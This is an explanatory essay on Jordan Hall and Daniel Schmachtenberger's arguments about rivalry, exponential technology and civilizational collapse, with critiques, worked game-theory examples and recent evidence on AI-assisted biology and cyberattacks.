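# Jordan Hall and Daniel Schmachtenberger on existential risk and civilizational design

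## Who Hall and Schmachtenberger are and what they have said together

Jordan Hall (formerly Jordan Greenhall) and Daniel Schmachtenberger are business partners who speak and write about the future of civilization. Since about 2017 they have argued that the competition that large societies have always lived by becomes fatal once technology is powerful enough, and that people must learn a new way to coordinate or their civilization will be destroyed. The technologies they have in mind include artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, gene editing and industrial extraction. They have made most of this argument in recorded conversation, at a few joint events and in many separate interviews, though Hall has also written some essays. Much of what passes as their common view may therefore have been stated by only one of them, and the other may not agree.

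### Careers

Hall came to the subject from business. He told the podcast Future Thinkers that he had spent a good fifteen years building technology companies. The best known is DivX, which made video-compression software. According to the notes to Life is Festival's *Finding Sovereignty in a Mad World*, he co-founded the company and spent five years on the board of trustees of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. Hall credits the institute as the first group he knows of that tried to get scientists to drop the assumptions of their own disciplines, so that a physicist and an economist could together see a problem that neither could see from within their own field. He thinks its members are much better at this than most people but still not very good, because they grew up with 20th-century habits of mind.

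Schmachtenberger's public biography is less detailed than Hall's. Jim Rutt, a former technology executive, interviewed him on The Jim Rutt Show podcast in 2019. In the show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Rutt introduces him as an independent thinker on the future of civilization and as co-founder and a director of research and development at Neurohacker Collective. Schmachtenberger later became a founding member of the Consilience Project, which, according to the notes to The Great Simplification's *Bend not Break #3*, aims to improve public sensemaking and dialogue. He introduced the project in Rebel Wisdom's film *War on Sensemaking V*.

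Hall and Schmachtenberger co-founded Neurohacker Collective, which sells nootropics, supplements meant to sharpen thinking. Hall was its chairman in 2019. On a later episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt read out a statement from the company's website in which Hall said that humanity is in a transition that will likely kill everyone but might end very well, and that getting through it will require, among other things, a "significant upgrade of our individual and collective capacity for thought and action." The company has a financial interest in people believing that last claim, though this has no bearing on whether the rest of the statement is true.

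Hall also helped to start Game B, with Rutt and others. In the same conversation, evidently from late 2019, Hall recalled that the group had met in person about six years earlier, so around 2013, to work out what might replace the present way of running large societies. They called the replacement Game B. The group got stuck and dispersed, or in Rutt's phrase went into "spore mode". By 2019 a Facebook group, a Twitter hashtag and a shared document of links had grown up around the term, and Hall said he had spoken directly with almost none of the people using it on Twitter. According to Denizen's *Governance with Forrest Landry*, the philosopher and engineer Forrest Landry worked closely with both Hall and Schmachtenberger in the Game B movement. That describes the movement as a whole and is not evidence that Schmachtenberger belonged to the 2013 group.

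### The joint recordings

The earlier of the two main joint recordings is "The Transition", a public evening in Encinitas, north of San Diego. Schmachtenberger, Hall (then Greenhall) and Landry each gave a short talk and then answered questions from a moderator, Andrew Hewitt. Hall guessed that about 300 people had come. The published transcript has no date, but the most likely year is 2017, though the last weeks of 2016 are possible. The event must have taken place after the November 2016 election, because Hall opened by thanking "president Donald James Trump" for an election that had shaken good people awake. His advice to those still angry or frightened about the result suggests the election was recent. He also put the world's population at 7.5 billion, roughly the figure for 2017.

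Hewitt told the audience that the idea for the evening came from a dinner where Hall described sitting between Schmachtenberger and Landry as a kind of translator, because they had developed something close to a private language. Hewitt wanted to put this on stage. Schmachtenberger thought that was a terrible idea because nobody would understand them, so they settled on something the audience could follow. Hall spoke about why existing institutions cannot cope, Schmachtenberger about rivalry and powerful technology, and Landry about principles of design. By then the three had a think tank called Deep Code, and Hall mentioned in passing that he and Schmachtenberger "work together in a business".

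On stage, Hall and Schmachtenberger agreed about a good deal, and each kept picking up and extending the other's terms. Schmachtenberger broke in before the first talk to say that they did not see themselves as having solutions, and he later explained that Landry could take him and Hall seriously without agreeing with everything they said. Hewitt's last question, about each man's "big bet", drew three quite different answers. Landry named a theory of ethics, Hall said love, and Schmachtenberger started with economics and ended with a set of changes that would have to happen together.

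The other recording is *Making Sense of Sensemaking*, a conversation of about two hours and forty minutes between Hall, Schmachtenberger and Jamie Wheal, a writer on flow states and human performance. It premiered publicly on 4 September 2019, the date announced in *Collective Intelligence Series* (2019), a set of films from the British interview channel Rebel Wisdom. The channel had first shown it to paying members, with whom it was by far the most popular film, and had advertised it to potential subscribers on the page for an interview between Hall and the psychologist John Vervaeke. The three men recorded the conversation before September 2019, but the exact date is unclear. They discuss how groups might think together, a subject Hall and Landry had already pressed on the Encinitas audience.

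### Complicated and complex systems

Hall ended his opening talk at The Transition with a way of sorting systems that he took from the Cynefin framework of Dave Snowden, a Welsh management researcher. Hall's version classifies systems by their "state space", the full set of conditions a system can be in. A simple system, such as a pendulum or a game of tic-tac-toe, has so few states that a child can learn them all by watching. A complicated system, such as Hall's example of the Boeing 777, has far more states than one person could master, but those states do not change. A crew of experts can therefore work through them and write a manual that stays correct.

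A complex system does change. Its parts feed back on one another, it evolves, and it acquires new capacities, so nobody can predict precisely what a given decision will do to it. Hall's examples were bodies, minds, relationships, ecologies and economies, or in his words "all the stuff we actually care about". Schmachtenberger added that people design an airliner from the outside, whereas a living thing organizes itself.

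Hall applied this to institutions. He argued that modern civilization is extraordinarily good at building complicated things and uses them to manage complex ones. Whenever the complex thing changes, as it always will, the managers add machinery to deal with the new way of failing. Eventually the machinery becomes too complicated for anyone to manage and breaks down into chaos, the fourth of Snowden's conditions. Hall thinks people have been doing this for at least 15,000 years, so the pattern alone doesn't explain why the breakdown should be global and should come now. He and Schmachtenberger explain both by pointing to technology.

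Real systems are also harder to sort into complicated and complex than Hall made it seem on stage. He listed the national energy grid as complicated, along with the 777. But in the late 2019 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, he used the grid to illustrate how a technological society becomes fragile, open to disturbances that set off a cascade of others, which sounds much more like his complex systems. Whether the grid counts as complicated depends on whether one includes its operators, its markets and the weather. Classifying most of the institutions Hall wants to criticize also depends on what one counts as part of them.

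### Exponential technology, sensemaking, Game A and Game B

They use "exponential technology" to mean technology whose power multiplies because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Schmachtenberger's examples in Encinitas were biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing, where Moore's law describes the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He said that the next phase of such a curve can bring as much change as the entire curve up to that point, and that most people have no intuition for this. His claim holds for any quantity that doubles every period. When it grows from 8 to 16, for example, it adds as much as it had reached in all the periods before. Computing has a long measured record of such growth, but he gave no figures for the other two fields, where he asserted the same pattern.

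Sensemaking is working out, alone or together, what is true and important enough to act on. Schmachtenberger described it as a loop in which a person takes in information, processes it and acts. No individual can complete that loop for something like the state of the oceans, so people have to treat one another as sensors and process the information together. Hall said he had spent the past year taking in information from hundreds of sources, chosen to be independent of one another, and still could not make sense of events very well. He told Future Thinkers that this is hard because the world now changes faster than anyone can repair their model of it. He said people build that model while growing up and rely on it as adults, with perhaps two or three major repairs in a century.

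The meaning of "sensemaking" tends to broaden in use, though the plain definition Schmachtenberger gave in Encinitas is clear enough to work with. The anthropologist Christopher Kavanagh and the psychologist Matthew Browne discussed the 2019 film in a 2022 episode of Decoding the Gurus, *Making Sense about Making Sense of Sensemaking*. In their notes, they compare defining sensemaking to "trying to staple a jellyfish to a wall", which is a fair criticism of how the term gets used.

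Game A is Hall's name for the competitive, hierarchical way of organizing large societies that has prevailed since the first civilizations. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8*, he said that for tens of thousands of years people lived in bands below the Dunbar number, the limit of about 150 people whom one person can know well. When a band outgrew the limit, it split and part of it moved away. Once the good land was full, this stopped working, and the main pressure on a group came from other groups. Game A was the set of techniques, including writing and settled agriculture, that groups developed in response. It had to solve three problems at once: getting a living from nature, holding out against rival groups, and keeping internal defection from breaking up a population far above the Dunbar number. Hall, who is not a prehistorian, warned that most of this account was at best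 rough and that a sizeable part of it was probably wrong.

Game B is whatever comes after Game A. Hall thinks no single definition is enough, so he offers several and hopes listeners will notice what they have in common. One, which draws directly on Snowden, defines Game B as the capacity to navigate complexity without resorting to complicated systems.

### Debts, credits and parallels

Hall acknowledged that he took his starting point from Snowden. Schmachtenberger's largest acknowledged influence is Landry, who wrote *An Immanent Metaphysics* and, according to the biographical page *Forrest Landry*, has also worked on large computing projects for the FBI and the Library of Congress. The host of Accidental Gods' *Meeting the World unmasked* had the impression that Landry "fed deeply" into Schmachtenberger's work. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that Landry had helped him understand much of the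 difference between technology and evolution: mutation affects both predator and prey, so neither gets far ahead, whereas a toolmaker can gain an enormous advantage in very little time. He bases his whole account of why rivalry has become dangerous on that contrast.

Schmachtenberger, talking to Rutt, cited Joseph Tainter, the anthropologist who wrote *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, along with Jared Diamond and others, for the observation that civilizations have life cycles and decay from within. Tainter's main thesis is that societies solve problems by adding complexity and get less and less in return. Hall's picture of institutions that keep adding machinery until they fail is much closer to that thesis, but in Encinitas he named only Snowden. Hall would also mostly use the word "complicated" for the offices, ranks and specialists that Tainter calls complexity.

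The two men also credit each other. When Hall described Game A to Rutt in late 2019 as growing technological power in a context of constant competition, he credited "my friend Daniel" with the idea of rivalrous game theory and the conclusion that the process is self-terminating. This is consistent with the Encinitas transcript, in which Schmachtenberger says, with Hall beside him, that godlike power without wisdom is "inexorably self-terminating". Schmachtenberger told the same audience that Hall had written extensively about collective sensemaking. It is unclear which of them the phrase "war on sense-making" came from. Hall told Rutt it was a term he had used, but Schmachtenberger had appeared that August in Rebel Wisdom's *The War on Sensemaking* (2019). They evidently worked on wording together. Hall told Future Thinkers that he, Schmachtenberger and Landry had decided to be careful with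 the word "swarm" for the kind of group intelligence they hoped for, because the metaphor was easy and wrong.

Other parallels between the two men's ideas rest only on similarities between separate interviews, without a joint appearance or a credit. Rutt's seventh and eighth episodes are the best example. Schmachtenberger said that tools had let humans become the top predator in every environment without waiting for their genes to change, and that whenever someone deploys a new advantage, rivals see it, copy it and improve on it. Hall said that early bands spread from niche to niche by means of culture, and that Game A societies then forced their neighbours to flee, submit or adopt the same methods. The accounts fit together well, but Schmachtenberger starts from abstraction, the ability to grasp what sharpness is and so make a sharper stone, while Hall starts from the number of people who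 can act as one group.

Hall and Schmachtenberger did not reach the same result independently, as they had been talking for years. They also had friends in common, including the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein, whom both men quote. Schmachtenberger said on Weinstein's DarkHorse Podcast that Hall had introduced them. Rutt, who asked the questions in both episodes, had helped to invent Game B.

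## Why they think rivalry and powerful technology end in collapse

Schmachtenberger and Hall both note that most earlier civilizations fell, and argue that the next fall will be far worse. Earlier collapses were local. Hall told The Jim Rutt Show in August 2019 that when Rome fell, China was more or less fine, and the damage on the scale of humanity wasn't that great. (He placed this in the Han period, which had ended more than two centuries before the western empire fell.) Today nearly everyone depends on the same trade, technology and atmosphere, so nobody would escape the collapse.

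Each man has his own list of what drives it.

### Schmachtenberger's three generator functions

Schmachtenberger told The Jim Rutt Show that dealing with catastrophic risks one at a time doesn't gain much time. If people prevent a world war, they still face ecological collapse, engineered diseases and runaway AI. He therefore looks for "generator functions", underlying causes that each produce many risks, and names three.

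The one he talks about most is rivalrous games multiplied by exponential technology. In a rivalrous game, a person, company or country can get ahead at the expense of others or of what everyone shares. Since rivals copy and improve on every new advantage, everyone's power keeps growing. If each win does some harm, the harm grows with the power until a finite planet can't absorb it. He told the audience at The Transition that people who fight with spears kill some people, and people who extract resources with axes damage some ecosystems. With nuclear weapons and industrial machinery, the damage is so great that it harms the winner too.

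Players who see this coming still can't stop, because they are in a multipolar trap, where each must do the harmful thing or lose to those who do. A company that dumps its waste in the river has better margins than one that cleans it up, so the others start dumping too, until the fish die. Schmachtenberger's example from AI was Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI because he was worried about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), and later told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had basically given up on preventing the danger. OpenAI has since become one of the leading competitors in the race to build such AI, which fits Schmachtenberger's account. Hall said on The Jim Rutt Show in late 2019 that AI researchers at Google knew they were in an arms race that made them reckless, but kept going because somebody else would otherwise get ahead.

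The argument did not begin with AI, though. At The Transition, Schmachtenberger and colleagues never mentioned AI by name. Hall spoke of self-driving cars and robots taking people's jobs, and thought that in 20 years, if things went right, nobody would need to work. Schmachtenberger said that technological unemployment would end capitalism and make replacing it possible. By 2019 both men treated AI as one more technology that rivals race to build.

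Rivalry also damages sensemaking. Knowing something a competitor doesn't is an advantage, so people hide what they know and spread falsehoods to mislead others. Schmachtenberger sees this at every scale, including between two intelligence agencies of one country competing for the same budget and between two officials in one agency competing for the same promotion. Information technology lets people tailor the falsehoods to each target. People end up with more power to act but less understanding of what their actions will do.

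Schmachtenberger's next generator function is the replacement of complex systems by the complicated ones that depend on them. Complex systems such as forests and bodies can repair themselves, while complicated ones such as laptops can't. People turn trees into planks and planks into houses, and each step produces something more fragile than what it used up. People also don't stop when they have enough. Schmachtenberger cites the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource because new uses become profitable. This can happen but isn't automatic. If a machine needs 20 per cent less energy for the same work, people must get 25 per cent more work out of it before total energy use returns to its earlier level.

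The remaining generator function consists of two claims. The first is that breaking things is easier than building them, which matters when somebody means to do harm. The second is that inventing a technology takes much less work than making sure it has no bad effects, so it can do harm that nobody intended. The plough relieved local famines but helped turn land into desert. The combustion engine rid cities of horse manure but contributed to climate change and wars over oil. In each case, people solved a narrow problem with something powerful enough to disrupt many other things.

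The argument about rivalry is the most important of the three, and it depends on two premises that Schmachtenberger mostly asserts. He says that nobody can stop exponential technology, and he assumes that harm grows in step with power. Neither always holds. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to roughly 12,000, although the countries that own them are still rivals. Governments also phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, while the companies that made them went on competing. These cases show that rivals can sometimes limit a particular harm while remaining rivals, though they don't show that people will manage the same with AI or gene editing, which are harder to count and easier to copy.

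### Hall's "three plus one"

Hall uses his list to explain why no Game A society lasts, which is a slightly different question. He counts three old ways that societies fail, "plus one" that is new.

The first is internal defection, in which members enrich themselves at the expense of the whole. Cheats don't get far in a band below the Dunbar number. A large society has to rely on formal roles and rules. Families, cliques and mafias look for the gaps between them, and the authorities respond with more rules, which create more gaps. Hall compares the cheats to a fungus on the International Space Station that has outlasted everything the crew used against it. He finds the same pattern in Chinese dynasties, where some group, perhaps the court eunuchs, learns to exploit the system after three or four generations of good order.

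Hall takes from Tainter the idea that a society can fail because its upkeep keeps rising. He says people in 19th-century Pennsylvania may have needed only a shovel and a bucket to get oil. By the time of Deepwater Horizon, the offshore rig that exploded in 2010, getting oil required a vast technical apparatus and specialists trained for decades to run it. Society grows used to the surplus and the easy deposits run out. Maintaining the same surplus then takes more and more effort, and the specialists can't easily switch to other work.

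Societies also face outside rivals. The Germanic peoples on Rome's border spent generations adopting the best Roman techniques, which was much easier than inventing them, while corruption weakened the empire from within. Hall thinks defection, upkeep and rivals together brought down the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean.

After each of these collapses, people could start again with much of the old knowledge. Hall even says Game A evolved through collapse. Exponential technology is the "plus one" because it has its own end point and could make a restart impossible. Hall estimated that if farming fell back to pre-industrial methods, it could feed only about a billion people. The other seven billion would fight to survive, many of them with modern weapons. His estimate is rough but not absurd, since the world had about a billion people in 1800. He doesn't explain why farming would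 fall back that far when he also says knowledge tends to survive a collapse.

Two items on Hall's list, outside rivals and exponential technology, together amount to Schmachtenberger's first generator function. Both men also draw on Tainter, but Hall worries about the burden of maintaining complicated machinery, and Schmachtenberger about losing living systems that maintain themselves. Hall lists internal defection separately, whereas Schmachtenberger treats it as rivalry on a smaller scale. Schmachtenberger also describes a gap between inventing a technology and checking that it is safe, which has no counterpart on Hall's list.

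Hall's historical evidence is weaker than his confidence suggests. He mostly describes the fall of states and dynasties. When a Chinese dynasty fell, another took over and Chinese civilization continued. The record is therefore much better evidence that no regime lasts than that no civilization of this type can last.

### The trap in numbers

The following example illustrates the argument, though its numbers don't come from Hall or Schmachtenberger. Suppose two rivals can each act harmfully or hold back. Whoever acts harmfully gains 3*k*, where *k* is the power of their technology, but each harmful act makes both rivals lose 2*k*.

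Each rival gains 3*k* and loses 2*k* by acting harmfully, so each does *k* better by acting harmfully than by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore act harmfully, and each loses another 2*k* from the other's act, ending at −*k*. If both had held back, each would have ended at 0.

Now let *k* double every round, and suppose that nobody recovers from damage above 20 in a single round.

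| Round | *k* | Damage to each rival (4*k*) | Net result for each (−*k*) | Penalty that would stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | −2 | more than 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | −4 | more than 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | −8 | more than 8 |

The third round looks bad but survivable, and the fourth is fatal. If damage accumulated without repair, the third round would already be fatal, because 4, 8 and 16 add up to 28.

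Anyone who can fine a harmful act by more than *k* can stop the race, even if the rivals don't become better people. But the fine has to grow with the technology. A fixed fine of 5 would work for three rounds but fail in the fourth, which kills the rivals.

### Rutt's objection: tax the harm

Rutt put this alternative to Schmachtenberger but said it was not necessarily his own view. He argued that democracies could get money out of politics and make people pay for the harm they do to others. He proposed a few strong taxes instead of many detailed rules, including a 200 per cent tax on advertising and a carbon tax that would start at $50 a ton and rise by $10 a year for 15 years, to $200. If China refused to collect such a carbon tax, the countries that did could put an equivalent tariff on Chinese goods.

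In the example's terms, Rutt's carbon tax is a penalty that quadruples in 15 years, so it could keep up with a temptation that doubles every seven and a half years. That may be plenty for carbon, where cheaper clean energy reduces the temptation, but it would be far too slow for a technology whose rewards double every year.

Schmachtenberger replied that the whole approach is "formally impossible". People create states to get out of multipolar traps, he said, because a state can force everyone to keep an agreement. But states are caught in the same kind of trap with one another, and nobody can force a country that has nuclear weapons. If America imposed the tariff, Brazil and Russia might go on buying from China, their economies would get ahead, and American voters would demand repeal. Inside each country, the people who write and enforce the law have their own careers and incomes to consider.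 An industry that stands to lose from a law can fund the other candidate, hide the money, or move its headquarters abroad. Rutt added the economist Mancur Olson's point that small groups with a lot at stake usually beat large groups in which each person has little at stake.

The European Union has since tried something very close to Rutt's tariff, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which entered its full phase on 1 January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad from the charge. Under the rules in force at the start, importers buy their first certificates in 2027 for goods imported in 2026, and the charge reaches its full rate in 2034.

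Lawmakers in a large bloc did pass such a levy, despite loud objections from trading partners, so "formally impossible" was wrong at least about that. The deduction also gives other governments a reason to collect the money themselves. China, the defector in both men's example, has run a national carbon market since 2021, though at much lower prices than Europe's, and Brazil passed a law to set one up in 2024. It is hard to say how much the European levy influenced either. Schmachtenberger's reply still has some force. Chinese steel sold to Brazil isn't subject to the European charge, and voters sometimes get carbon taxes repealed, as Australians did in 2014, two years after theirs began. He gave good reasons to expect such taxes to be late, partial and under constant attack, but those reasons fall far short of proving that the taxes can't work.

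### Is the list complete, and is safety "NP hard"?

Schmachtenberger told Rutt that one could prove that all catastrophic risks arise from his three generator functions. He did not give the proof, saying it would take longer than they had. Yet when he listed existential risks for Future Thinkers, he included asteroids, solar flares and very large volcanic eruptions, which rivalry doesn't cause.

Fragile technology can make such an event much worse. His example was a solar flare that burns out the cooling systems of nuclear power stations. But a large enough asteroid would be catastrophic even without human technology. The claim is more plausible if it covers only dangers that people create, as his list of examples for Rutt seems to. Even then, his list of causes varied. He also told Future Thinkers that the loss of sensemaking was the real existential risk, and that another driver was the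 habit of reducing many kinds of value to one number, so that a tree that shelters birds and holds soil in place becomes $10,000 worth of planks. Both fit the three generator functions only if those are defined so broadly that they cover almost any mistake.

Some effective altruists, who try to work out where effort does the most good, doubt that one remedy could address so many risks. A remedy that must work on all of them is less likely to exist than several specialised ones. If it had an independent, even chance of working on each of five risks, it would succeed on all five about 3 per cent of the time. On Schmachtenberger's account, the chances are not independent, because the risks share causes. That answer depends on his list of causes, which he has not shown to be complete. Specialised measures also have more value than he suggested to Rutt, since he told Future Thinkers that people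 might deflect asteroids and protect the cooling systems of power stations.

Schmachtenberger said that inventing a technology takes work "expressible as a polynomial", while checking its safety is "NP hard". In computer science, a polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Schmachtenberger neither stated the safety problem exactly nor proved that those other problems can be translated into it, as a proof of NP-hardness requires, so he was using "NP hard" as a metaphor for "very hard".

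The NP-hard metaphor isn't very good, because computers solve many practical cases of NP-hard problems, such as scheduling and route planning, every day. Schmachtenberger means that a new technology enters a world that changes in response to it, and nobody can list all the effects in advance. Rutt agreed at once but gave a different reason, that tiny differences at the start can completely change how a complex system develops. Schmachtenberger is right that it is usually easier to make something than to foresee everything it will do. But engineers and regulators can run useful tests without foreseeing everything. Drug trials miss some side effects and still keep many dangerous drugs off the market.

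### Do small groups gain catastrophic power?

Much of the urgency comes from the claim that smaller and smaller groups can do more and more damage. Only a few states could build nuclear weapons, and they could watch and deter one another. Hall said in late 2019 that gene editing was about to give large criminal organizations abilities that only the United States and the Soviet Union once had. Schmachtenberger imagined an individual with a pandemic-type weapon based on a gene drive, set to go off if anyone interfered. He said no law could restrain such a person short of a state that watches everybody. This is a poor example, because a gene drive spreads a gene from parents to offspring and would take centuries to move through a human population. An engineered virus would be a better example.

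Hong and colleagues tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomized trial of its kind. They had 153 novices do biology tasks in a laboratory, some with help from large language models and some without. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks. This is good evidence that a model can score high on written biology tests without making a beginner a capable experimenter. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists or the well-funded criminals Hall had in mind, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

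In computer security the trend is closer to what Hall and Schmachtenberger expected. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in attacks that use AI since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers take software built for testing an organization's defences and run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. They work faster, more cheaply and more persistently than before. But the change is limited, as the title of the NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) indicates. The attackers exploit known flaws, with tools that typical attackers could already get.

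Defenders use AI too. In early November 2026, NCSC head Richard Horne pointed out that Linux maintainers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in their system's core during the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This reassurance may not last. In December the agency followed up with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

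The evidence so far supports half of Hall and Schmachtenberger's claim, that more people can do a moderate amount of damage. There is no comparable evidence yet for the other half, that small groups can cause a catastrophe, but a warning that waited for such evidence would come too late to be of much use.

### Forecasts that have come due

Most of the argument has no dates, but Hall twice gave one. At The Transition, most likely in 2017, he told the audience about conversations in which people thought it "quite likely" that the oceans would be dead within seven years. He added "that's the clock", so he evidently took the forecast seriously. The seven years ended around 2024. The oceans have become warmer and more acidic, and coral reefs have suffered badly, but the oceans are nowhere near dead. Schmachtenberger was more careful. He told Future Thinkers that estimates of how long corals had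 left varied so widely that acidification was either the most important issue or one that could wait quite a while.

Hall made his other dated forecast in August 2019, when he said on The Jim Rutt Show that China's system might be the last gasp of Game A, because its social credit scheme tries to manage complex human beings with a huge set of complicated rules. He gave it about seven years. In August 2026, the Communist Party was still firmly in power. The forecast was approximate, but Hall presented it as a consequence of his model of Game A, so its failure counts against the model, or at least against his estimate of how quickly Game A would collapse.

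Schmachtenberger also expects China's approach to fail, because he thinks a state that controls its people so tightly will innovate too slowly to keep up. He didn't say when, so the prediction can't be proved wrong at any particular time.

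## The civilization they propose and how it would be reached

At The Transition, Schmachtenberger and colleagues spent more time on what a lasting civilization would have to be like than on how to build one. Schmachtenberger's main requirement was that nobody should be able to profit from harming other people or the commons, because "you cannot prevent harm that you are incenting." People would also need good reasons to share honest information, since they can't coordinate while everyone is hiding something. Hall told The Jim Rutt Show in August 2019 that Game B also has to extend the trust of a small band to more than 150 people at first and eventually to 8 billion. He said this was still the problem he and Rutt had started with.

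Schmachtenberger calls a system anti-rivalrous if each person's gain also benefits the others. No society could meet that standard all the time, because two people will sometimes want the same job or want to marry the same person. He conceded at The Transition that nobody can take everyone fully into account and that he meant the standard as a direction to move in. That is sensible, but many ordinary reforms also move in that direction, including the taxes on harm that he dismissed when Rutt proposed them.

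### Transparency and shared goods

Schmachtenberger takes his model of honesty from the tribe. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that when a few dozen people live together, they see nearly everything the others do, so they soon catch anyone who lies. In a large society, people can harm strangers and hide it. To fix this without a surveillance state, he wants people to know one another well enough to notice when someone is becoming dangerous, and to help that person. His example was the mass shooter whose neighbours say afterwards that he kept to himself.

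Rutt answered that anthropologists find sociopaths in practically every society, at a rate of at least half a per cent, so any new system needs defences against them. Schmachtenberger compared a sociopath to a cancer cell. He said such a cell can normally affect only the cells around it, which can repair or kill it, but technology lets one bad cell reach the whole body.

He didn't tell Rutt how millions of strangers could watch over one another as members of a tribe do. At The Transition he had proposed a "real-time balance sheet of the commons", in which sensors, satellites and people would continuously report the state of the natural and built world. This would make it much harder to hide a polluted river but would reveal little about lies in a budget meeting. Whoever ran the sensors would also have a great deal of power.

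Landry described a related danger that same evening, saying that if everyone polices everyone else, people lose their privacy and submit to "the tyranny of the consensus". He preferred rules like the protocols that let computers exchange data, which need no enforcer because a machine that breaks them can't communicate. That works when cheats need the cooperation of the people they cheat, but a company can dump waste in a river without the cooperation of anyone downstream.

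Schmachtenberger's most radical proposal is to replace private property with access to shared goods. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he knew of no way to achieve all this while private property exists. Owners keep others from using what they own, and its value rises when it is scarce, so they gain by hoarding. Supermarket customers, by contrast, don't bring their own shopping carts, and they don't mind other people using one, because the shop has enough for its busiest hour. He thinks cities could share vehicles in the same way and need only about a twentieth as many. Such sharing is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use doesn't hurt anyone else. It becomes anti-rivalrous when people use the shared vehicles and workshops to make things that others enjoy, and earn respect for what they contribute instead of what they own.

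The shopping cart is an odd example because it belongs to the supermarket, and many supermarkets require a coin to use one because customers otherwise leave them in the car park. The figure for vehicles is optimistic. Cars are parked about 95 per cent of the time, so a twentieth of them would be enough if people travelled evenly through the day and night, but travel peaks at rush hour. Some things, such as a good surgeon's time or a house by the sea, will never be plentiful when demand is highest, and Schmachtenberger didn't say how to decide who gets them.

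Rutt had mentioned Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied communities that manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation, some of which have done so for centuries. Fishermen in such places can own their boats and still look after the fishing ground together, so private property doesn't rule out a well-kept commons, at least locally. The communities that succeed usually have clear membership rules and penalize cheats.

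### Sovereignty, then coherence

Hall starts with individual sovereignty, by which he means a person's ability to perceive, think and choose well without being driven by habit or emotional triggers. A sovereign person can listen to apparent nonsense with curiosity, in case it contains something useful. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that school and modern life have damaged people so badly that they operate at about 10 per cent of normal human capacity. He didn't say how anyone could measure this. He regards most of the work as healing, and thinks better parenting and nutrition might then add another 7 per cent or so.

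People with enough sovereignty can form a coherent group, which thinks and acts together without coercion. Hall said he had just talked to someone whose method could get a Christian fundamentalist and an atheist to think well together in a group of seven. He was trying out several such methods and planned to use the best to bring together groups that would design better methods. The internet would help find unusually talented people like the mathematician Ramanujan, whom English academics discovered largely by luck.

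Game B would also have no fixed social roles. In a hunter-gatherer band, the person who is best at making stone tools makes them until someone else does it better, whereas a king keeps his title even if he rules badly. Hall is right that titles protect incompetent people, but offices also limit power, since a judge can do only certain things and others can remove a bad one. Groups without official leaders tend to have unofficial ones, who are hard to remove because they hold no office.

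In Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, Hall used game theory to explain why trust is easier in small groups. People who will never meet again do best by cheating, while people who meet repeatedly can reward honesty and punish cheating. In the earlier example of the trap, a rival who cheats by acting harmfully while the other holds back gains *k*, and if both act harmfully, each loses *k*. Suppose they meet again with probability *p* after each round, and each holds back until the other cheats, then acts harmfully in every later round. Someone who cheats now gains *k* once but can expect to lose *k*(*p* + *p*² + ...) = *kp*/(1 − *p*) in later rounds, so cheating stops being worthwhile when *p* reaches one half.

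That result does not depend on how powerful the technology is. Neighbours who are likely to meet again can trust one another even with powerful tools, provided that neither can destroy the other in a single round. Trust between strangers is harder. They buy from one another online every day, but only because ratings, banks and courts keep track of who cheats, and those are the kind of complicated systems Hall hopes to outgrow.

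Rutt, who places coherence near the center of Game B, told Denizen that he could often achieve it with one other person. Three people made it harder and four harder still, and he told listeners to forget about it with 25 on a video call. This makes sense because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Seven people form 21 pairs, 150 form 11,175, and 2,500 form more than three million. Rutt would therefore keep communities close to the Dunbar number, or at most ten times larger, and connect them by agreed rules for messages, goods and migrants. His proposal is plausible, but somebody would have to apply those rules, and that would probably be a formal role.

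Hall, Schmachtenberger and Wheal took up these questions in the 2019 film *Making Sense of Sensemaking*. Rebel Wisdom presented it as a joint exploration of how to create decentralised collective intelligence and develop coherence, and mentioned no disagreement among the three. The podcast Decoding the Gurus found the film hopelessly obscure. According to the podcast's notes, Hall believes nobody can simply be told what sensemaking is.

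Hall gave something like a reply to Denizen when he said that definitions mislead people who want to be done with thinking, and that a description of Game B is useful only for giving a direction, as stars do for a sailor. People can explore something before they can define it. But in the same conversation Hall complained of "performative Game B", in which people convince themselves and others that they are changing when they aren't. If coherence is that easy to fake, he needs a test to distinguish real coherence from fake, and he didn't offer one.

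### How to design a civilization

At The Transition, Landry contributed a method of asking which conditions a design must meet (the necessary ones) and which set of conditions would guarantee that it works (a sufficient set). He doesn't try to maximize any one quantity. When people bring him an idea for a product, he asks whether they can get the materials, train the workers, write the instructions and deal with the product once the customer is finished with it. A single "no" can make the product fail, however good the rest is. He said the eye meets many such conditions at once, because it sees but also grows from nothing and heals itself.

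The method is sound, but the list for a civilization is unfinished. Landry told the audience that it was "unbounded", and that they didn't know whether everything on it was necessary or all of it together would be sufficient. Schmachtenberger was more confident in 2019, when he told Rutt that solving his three generator functions would be both necessary and sufficient.

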